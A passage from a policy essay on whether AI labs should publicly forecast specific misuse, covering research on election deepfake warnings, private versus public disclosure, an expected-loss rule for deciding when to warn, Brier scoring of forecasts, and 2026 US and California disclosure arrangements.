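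Simon and Altay reviewed what happened and concluded that the predicted effects did not appear. AI fakes circulated, but politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing votes with any tool. One analysis they cite pooled 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising and estimated an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. Voters' loyalties are long-standing, campaigns have trouble getting messages to the people they are aimed at, and targeting with AI has helped campaigns less than its promoters claimed.

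This explains well why a flood of fakes would change few votes, though it relies heavily on research into ordinary advertising. It applies less to a single fake that misleads voters about where to vote, or to tools better than those of 2024. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* concluded during 2024 that AI had changed the information landscape less than people expected, but listed cases in which people had used fakes against candidates and voters.

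Experiments on general deepfake warnings give little support to any claim by the forecasters that their warnings prevented the disaster. Such a claim is also impossible to test, because a forecast of "Armageddon" sets no threshold that an observer could check. Simon and Altay, who argued in 2023 that fears of AI misinformation were overblown, have a better record here.

The warnings also had harmful effects. Simon and Altay argue that the focus on AI drew attention away from more serious threats to elections, such as voter suppression and the intimidation of election officials. After months of public warnings about AI deception, a viral claim held that real photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fake, which the Atlantic Council (2024) described as a case of the liar's dividend.

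### Alarm and reassurance, side by side

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested how this kind of alarm affects people's political views. In May 2022 they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a more balanced one, or nothing. Both articles cited the same studies of how false news spreads, and the balanced one added research showing that few people see much of it. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. The table shows differences from the group that read nothing, on seven-point scales.

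| Outcome | Alarming article (95% interval) | Balanced article (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees made-up news as a problem for the country | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Supports heavy restrictions on online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Is satisfied with American democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |

The questions about restrictions included the trade-off, for example whether the government should act against false information even if that limits people's freedom to publish. Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results or their support for open debate or for democracy as a system.

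The alarming article had small effects, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Its effects on support for restrictions and on satisfaction were only just significant, and with seven outcomes tested, either could be chance. The two articles' effects on support for restrictions differed by 0.17 points, but the margin of error is probably about as large, so the experiment doesn't firmly show a difference. However, participants read only one short article, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reasonably expect the effects of such coverage to add up over years, though they did not test this.

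The "balanced" article was also close to reassuring. In a pilot with about 50 people per group, readers rated how big a problem each article made false news out to be. The alarming article scored 6.7 out of 7 and the balanced one 2.2. Reassurance is good only where the danger really is small, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch exclude countries at war, such as Ukraine, from their argument.

### Keeping both costs down

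Detail about the method helps attackers, while detail about the product, the date and the right response mostly helps defenders. PHP's October notice followed this division. A specific forecast can also turn out to be wrong in public, which embarrasses the forecaster but lets people learn how far to trust them.

The size of the audience affects both how much a warning helps attackers and how much harm a false alarm does. Research on markets for software flaws suggests that telling only the people who can make repairs helps attackers less, but everyone else stays exposed, as the makers of Ubuntu were to Heartbleed. A false alarm also does less harm to a small expert audience, because preparation like that before OpenSSL's 2022 patch stays useful. Readers of an alarming article about disinformation can do little except worry or ask the government to step in.

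Attackers benefit when so many warnings arrive that defenders fall behind, and false alarms do more damage when they are frequent and recent. Each additional general warning may also achieve less. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people who read neither article already rated made-up news at 5.6 out of 7 as a national problem, so the alarming article had little room to raise concern.

Forecasters can limit the damage afterwards by saying when a warning has ended and what happened. None of these studies tested whether admitting a false alarm restores trust, but the balanced article gives some reason for hope. It changed its readers' sense of danger almost five times as much as the alarming article changed other people's, and it was in effect a correction to years of alarming coverage.

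## Should AI labs publicly forecast specific misuse?

A misuse forecast is a published statement that a particular kind of AI-enabled harm is likely within a stated time. AI labs announce what their models can do and report misuse they have already stopped, but they rarely tell the public which attack to expect, by when, and how sure they are. Altman came close when he warned banks about voiceprints, but he gave no probability or date.

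Whether AI labs should publicly forecast specific misuse more often depends mainly on whether readers can act on the forecasts. Commentators also disagree about how much labs know, what attackers would learn, and whether to believe a company that sells the technology it warns about.

### What labs can and can't see

Labs test their models before release and can watch how customers use them afterwards. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, defends the misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, because only model providers have this evidence. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

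Forrester concludes from such reports that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods, such as phishing and writing malware. This supports public forecasts about common crimes, because those forecasts tell criminals almost nothing new.

Labs can't watch attackers who use somebody else's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that such models often have no restrictions or have ones that users can easily remove. Lab staff also don't know what hostile governments and terrorist groups intend to do. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that this knowledge is classified and that companies need it to make sense of theoretical risks. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

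A lab can estimate how much easier an attack has become, and an intelligence agency may know who wants to carry it out. Estimating the probability of the attack requires both kinds of information.

### Warning and selling

Critics object that a company can profit from alarm. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a friend who finds it "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering" that companies use as marketing. The security blog ramimac argues that security companies in general lose credibility when they tell people to be afraid and offer their own product as the only solution. Forrester defends the labs' reports but also calls them marketing, because they show customers that the lab detected and stopped the abuse.

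An independent test can settle part of this dispute. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* contrasts the charge that Anthropic's claims were a publicity stunt with an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks. The evaluation confirms that capability but doesn't measure how likely criminals are to use it.

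A lab can also publish true examples but leave out what readers need to judge them. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, compares Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos with responsible disclosure, but criticizes the company for never revealing how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. It also reports that a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller and cheaper public models. Aisle's result makes Mythos look less exceptional, but it also supports Anthropic's forecast that other people would soon have similar tools.

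Labs also have reasons to keep quiet. Hersman explains that export-control laws restrict sharing information that could help someone build a weapon, so a lab that passes on such a finding risks civil and criminal penalties and may be safer saying nothing. Lawyers also worry that competitors who pool information could breach antitrust law. A rule against public forecasts would remove one opportunity for self-promotion, but it would not remove these reasons for silence.

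### Telling defenders first

Most detailed proposals favour private notice. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. A lab or outside researcher who discovers a dangerous capability would tell a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the report to agencies and companies that can respond, giving them as much time as possible to act before the public learns about the capability. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, IAPS, the think tank behind the plan, proposed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the coordinator.

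In one of O'Brien and colleagues' worked examples, a lab finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and the lab use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that current definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague. With vague definitions, labs that fear liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator.

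Hersman wants a classified centre where labs and intelligence agencies exchange information, starting with biological threats. Biological attacks are rare and companies have no established way to discuss them with the government, whereas hacking is common and follows a fairly clear path from capability to harm. The centre would stay separate from law enforcement, and companies that shared information in good faith would have some legal protection. It would also use "tear lines", a method intelligence agencies use to produce a less secret version of a document for wider sharing. A lab could write a public forecast the same way.

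Private notice has drawbacks too. It reaches only the organisations the lab or the government chooses, and Just Security points out that poorly funded schools, hospitals and utilities were outside Glasswing and that European governments had little access to Mythos. Private access can also leak, as it did when a group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Outsiders can't check a private forecast, so a lab could later claim to have predicted an attack when it hadn't.

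Private warnings are of little use when an attack targets the public. They let a software company fix a flaw before its customers hear of it, but millions of families can't be warned privately about scam calls that imitate a relative's voice.

A government body could publish the forecast instead. It doesn't sell the model, and it can combine the lab's evidence with its own intelligence. CSIS wants the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse that ranks software flaws and shares guidance, and to make its reviews of new models as open as possible. But governments have their own interests, as Trump's unsupported claims about foreign interference showed. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for over two weeks, and Hersman thinks the episode left labs and officials with little trust in each other.

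The remaining compromise is for labs to tell defenders first and publish later. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, argues that the rules for early access can be public even when the technical details are not. Delay works well for software flaws because the lab can publish when the patch comes out. A wave of fraud has no patch date, so the lab has to choose when to publish, and each week it waits leaves more people unprepared.

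### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let p be the chance of the attack if nobody warns, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the loss that defenders avoid by acting on the warning, u the rise in the chance of attack because attackers learn something, and C the cost of the warning, including the cost of a possible false alarm. Without a warning, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is (p + u)(1 − r)L. The warning saves the difference, so the lab should warn if

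L × [p × r − u × (1 − r)] > C

Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of happening and would cost $100 million, and that issuing a warning costs $1 million and raises the chance of the attack to 32%.

| Share of the loss that defenders avoid (r) | Expected saving | Saving minus the $1 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.4 million | −$1.4 million |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 40% | $10.8 million | $9.8 million |

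The attack, the loss and the help to attackers are the same in all three rows, so the answer changes only because defenders can do more. In this example, the warning breaks even when defenders avoid about 9.4% of the loss.

If the warning worked no better than the Danish bank's message seems to have (r = 0), it would add $2 million to the expected loss before counting its cost. If it matched the Ugandan game's 20%, it would save $4.4 million. A lab warning that only tells people to be careful online would probably perform closer to the Danish message.

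Forecasting less likely attacks is also worthwhile when defenders can act on the warning. If they can avoid 40% of the loss, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 5.5%, but if they can avoid only 10%, the chance has to exceed 28%. This is one reason to publish the probability.

For a catastrophe, L is so large that C hardly matters, and the warning helps if

r > u / (p + u)

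If a biological attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and a public warning would raise that to 1.1 in 1,000, the warning would have to help defenders prevent at least 9% of the harm from an attack to offset the extra risk. Members of the public can do little about a new pathogen before an outbreak, so a public warning may prevent almost none of the harm. A private warning to health agencies and to companies that make DNA to order could prevent much more.

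The same method can compare a private warning with a public one. In the first example, if private notice let defenders avoid 30% of the loss, raised the chance of attack by only 0.2 points and cost $0.2 million, its net benefit would be about $8.7 million. If adding a public forecast raised the avoided share to 40% and the total increase in the chance of attack to two points, it would save another $1.9 million at an extra cost of $1 million. If the avoided share rose only to 35%, the forecast would save another $0.3 million and not be worth publishing. So private notice can provide most of the benefit when a few organisations control the defence.

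| Expected misuse | Who can reduce the harm | What attackers would learn | Sensible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices of relatives | Families, banks, phone companies | Almost nothing | Public forecast at once, with a code word or call-back |
| Cloned voices that pass bank checks | Banks that use voiceprints | A little | Notice to banks, then a public forecast after a short fixed delay |
| Attacks on an unpublished software flaw | The software's maker, then its users | A lot | Private notice, then publication with the patch |
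| Design of a dangerous pathogen | Health and security agencies, DNA suppliers | Possibly a lot | Classified or private notice, with few public details |

The rule counts a loss as avoided even if the criminals move to another victim, and it requires an estimate of u, which is hard to make. It also doesn't settle who should decide whether to warn. The public suffers most of L, while the lab bears much of C through embarrassment and legal risk, so a lab that considers only its own interests will sometimes keep quiet when it should warn. But if the warning advertises its product, the lab's share of C can be negative, and it will sometimes warn when the public would be better off without the warning. The critics who worry about marketing and Hersman, who worries about silence, could both be right about different warnings.

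### What a useful forecast contains

Labs already do much of the work needed to forecast specific misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes this work in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Staff imagine a severe outcome, work out who might cause it and how, and identify the steps where a model would help most. Each scenario specifies the attacker, the flaw, the techniques and the likely impact. The Forum recommends updating these threat models as attackers change their methods.

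A public forecast could keep the target and impact from such a scenario and leave out the flaw and the techniques. It should also include a probability, a time window, an audience, an action and a review date. The table shows Altman's July 2025 warning rewritten in this form. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Element | Altman's warning | A version that people could act on and check |
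|---|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals will beat voiceprint checks | Criminals pass a bank's voiceprint check with a cloned voice and steal at least $100,000, according to a bank, court or regulator |
| Probability | None | 60% |
| Time window | "Very, very soon" | By 31 December 2027 |
| Audience | Bankers at a conference | Every bank and credit union that accepts voiceprints |
| Action | Stop relying on voiceprints | Require a second check, not based on voice, before a new payee receives money |
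| Review | None | The lab publishes the result on 31 January 2028 |

The definition of the harm needs the most care, because the forecaster and the critics have to agree later on whether it happened. The labs' own risk thresholds show how difficult this is. Many depend on whether a model gives an attacker "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what that means. One of Meta's thresholds, widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, describes a harm rather than a capability, but it includes no figure for how much damage counts as widespread.

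The action a forecast recommends should not require the lab's product. A forecast of voice fraud that recommends calling a known number gives sceptics less reason to suspect a sales pitch than one that recommends a subscription. Labs could also follow ramimac's advice to security researchers, which is to point out when basic precautions are enough and to admit when a threat never caused real attacks.

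### Scoring the forecasts

In 1950, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A lab that gives a 60% chance that criminals will beat a voiceprint check gets a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if they do and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if they don't. One forecast is little evidence of the lab's accuracy, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten.

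| Event | Did it happen? | Lab's forecast | Score | Score of someone who always says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | No | 60% | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| D | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| E | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | 0.49 |

The alarmist scored better on the events that happened, which are the ones a company would mention in a press release, but the exaggeration shows in the average over all events. Always forecasting a reassuring 10% would score 0.33, which is better than the alarmist's score but worse than always forecasting 50%.

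Labs could still improve their scores by choosing easy questions. To prevent this, outsiders could choose some of the questions, and independent forecasters could answer the same ones. A lab that spots misuse before others do should score higher than those forecasters. Five forecasts would be too few to show a difference, so several labs would probably have to pool their records.

A warning that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm, so it would worsen the lab's forecasting score. The lab can avoid this by publishing two probabilities of the attack, such as 60% if most banks keep using voiceprints and 10% if most stop, and scoring only the one whose condition came true.

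Somebody also has to record the outcomes. CSIS proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking cyber breaches and that a new research centre take over routine data collection. The proposal has other aims, such as spotting similar attacks, but the same records could show whether a predicted attack occurred. Fraud would need a separate source, because victims often don't report it.

### Testing whether forecasts help

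A good Brier score would show that a lab predicts well, but testing whether its forecasts reduce harm requires comparing against a group that isn't warned, at least for a while.

Warnings are easiest to test when labs send them privately. A lab could list 400 banks that accept voiceprints, send the forecast to a random half immediately, and send it to the rest 30 days later. If 10% of the unwarned banks and 20% of the warned ones added a second identity check in that month, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Every bank would get the warning, and the delay would be shorter than many patches take.

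Measuring losses would require a far larger trial. If 1% of banks suffered such a theft while the second group waited, and the forecast halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 banks in each group. They could instead combine results from several forecasts, or measure how many banks take the precaution and estimate separately how well it works. They would also have to stop the trial if attacks began, because they could no longer justify withholding the warning.

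A lab could test a public forecast by posting it online and having its chatbot also show it to a random half of the users who ask about a suspicious call. Both groups would get the chatbot's usual advice. Since the other half could still read the forecast online, the test would measure the effect of showing it to people directly. Researchers could then ask users whether they had paid, or work with banks to compare losses among customers who had agreed to share their records.

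Measuring how much a forecast helps attackers would be much harder. A lab could choose at random which forecasts to publish and which to share only with defenders, as in the proposed trial of election warnings. But it would need more than 8,000 forecasts in each group to detect a rise in the chance of attack from 30% to 32%.

The decision doesn't always require such precision. If defenders avoid 40% of the loss, as in the example, the warning is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of attack from 30% to about 48%. About 110 forecasts in each group would be enough to detect a rise that large, which several labs might manage over a few years. Where defenders can do little, even a small rise could change the decision, so caution makes more sense than a trial.

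### Practice and rules in 2026

Under existing arrangements, labs mostly share information with other companies and with governments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they exchange information about flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements as a result but gives no figures.

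The Frontier Model Forum's guidance separates this continuous, voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. A public misuse forecast fits neither category, because it comes before the event and goes to everyone. The Forum's caution about publication partly explains this gap. Experts review all its material on AI and hacking for information hazards before release, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page. The Forum also plans to share some safety tools only privately, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

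AI labs share more with the American government than they did a year ago. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order ruled out mandatory licensing and created a clearinghouse for software flaws. In July, the White House said it would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share what advanced models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity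 Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

The 30 days give officials time to test a model and perhaps to warn the operators of power grids or hospitals. The order does not require anyone to tell the public what the tests suggest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies agreed to the framework in August, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources also said the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, which criminals can use without any lab noticing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, asked the president in a coalition letter to release the framework.

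The White House accord that six companies signed that month covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dated commitments involves warning the public about misuse.

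California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, goes furthest towards public disclosure. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and forbids them to lie about catastrophic risks, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The ban on lying appears to cover deliberately exaggerated alarms as well as false reassurance. Developers may remove details from these documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's guide.

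Every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The office receives these summaries in confidence, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation.

| Arrangement | What labs provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
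| Labs' threat reports | Accounts of past misuse | Everyone |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies |
| Federal framework | Access to a model before trusted partners get it | Government officials |
| SB 53 publications | Safety framework and a report on each model | Everyone, with some details removed |
| SB 53 quarterly assessments | Risks from the lab's internal use | California's emergency office |

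Labs could add dated forecasts to these channels without a new institution. They could file each forecast privately, publish a hash of it the same day, as Anthropic does with software flaws, and release the text when the patch is ready or the time window closes. The new auditors could check the outcomes and score the forecasts. Forecasts of everyday fraud would still need a different route, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Voice-cloning scams that target one household at a time would never reach that threshold. Their victims also most need public forecasts, because nobody can act on a private one for them.
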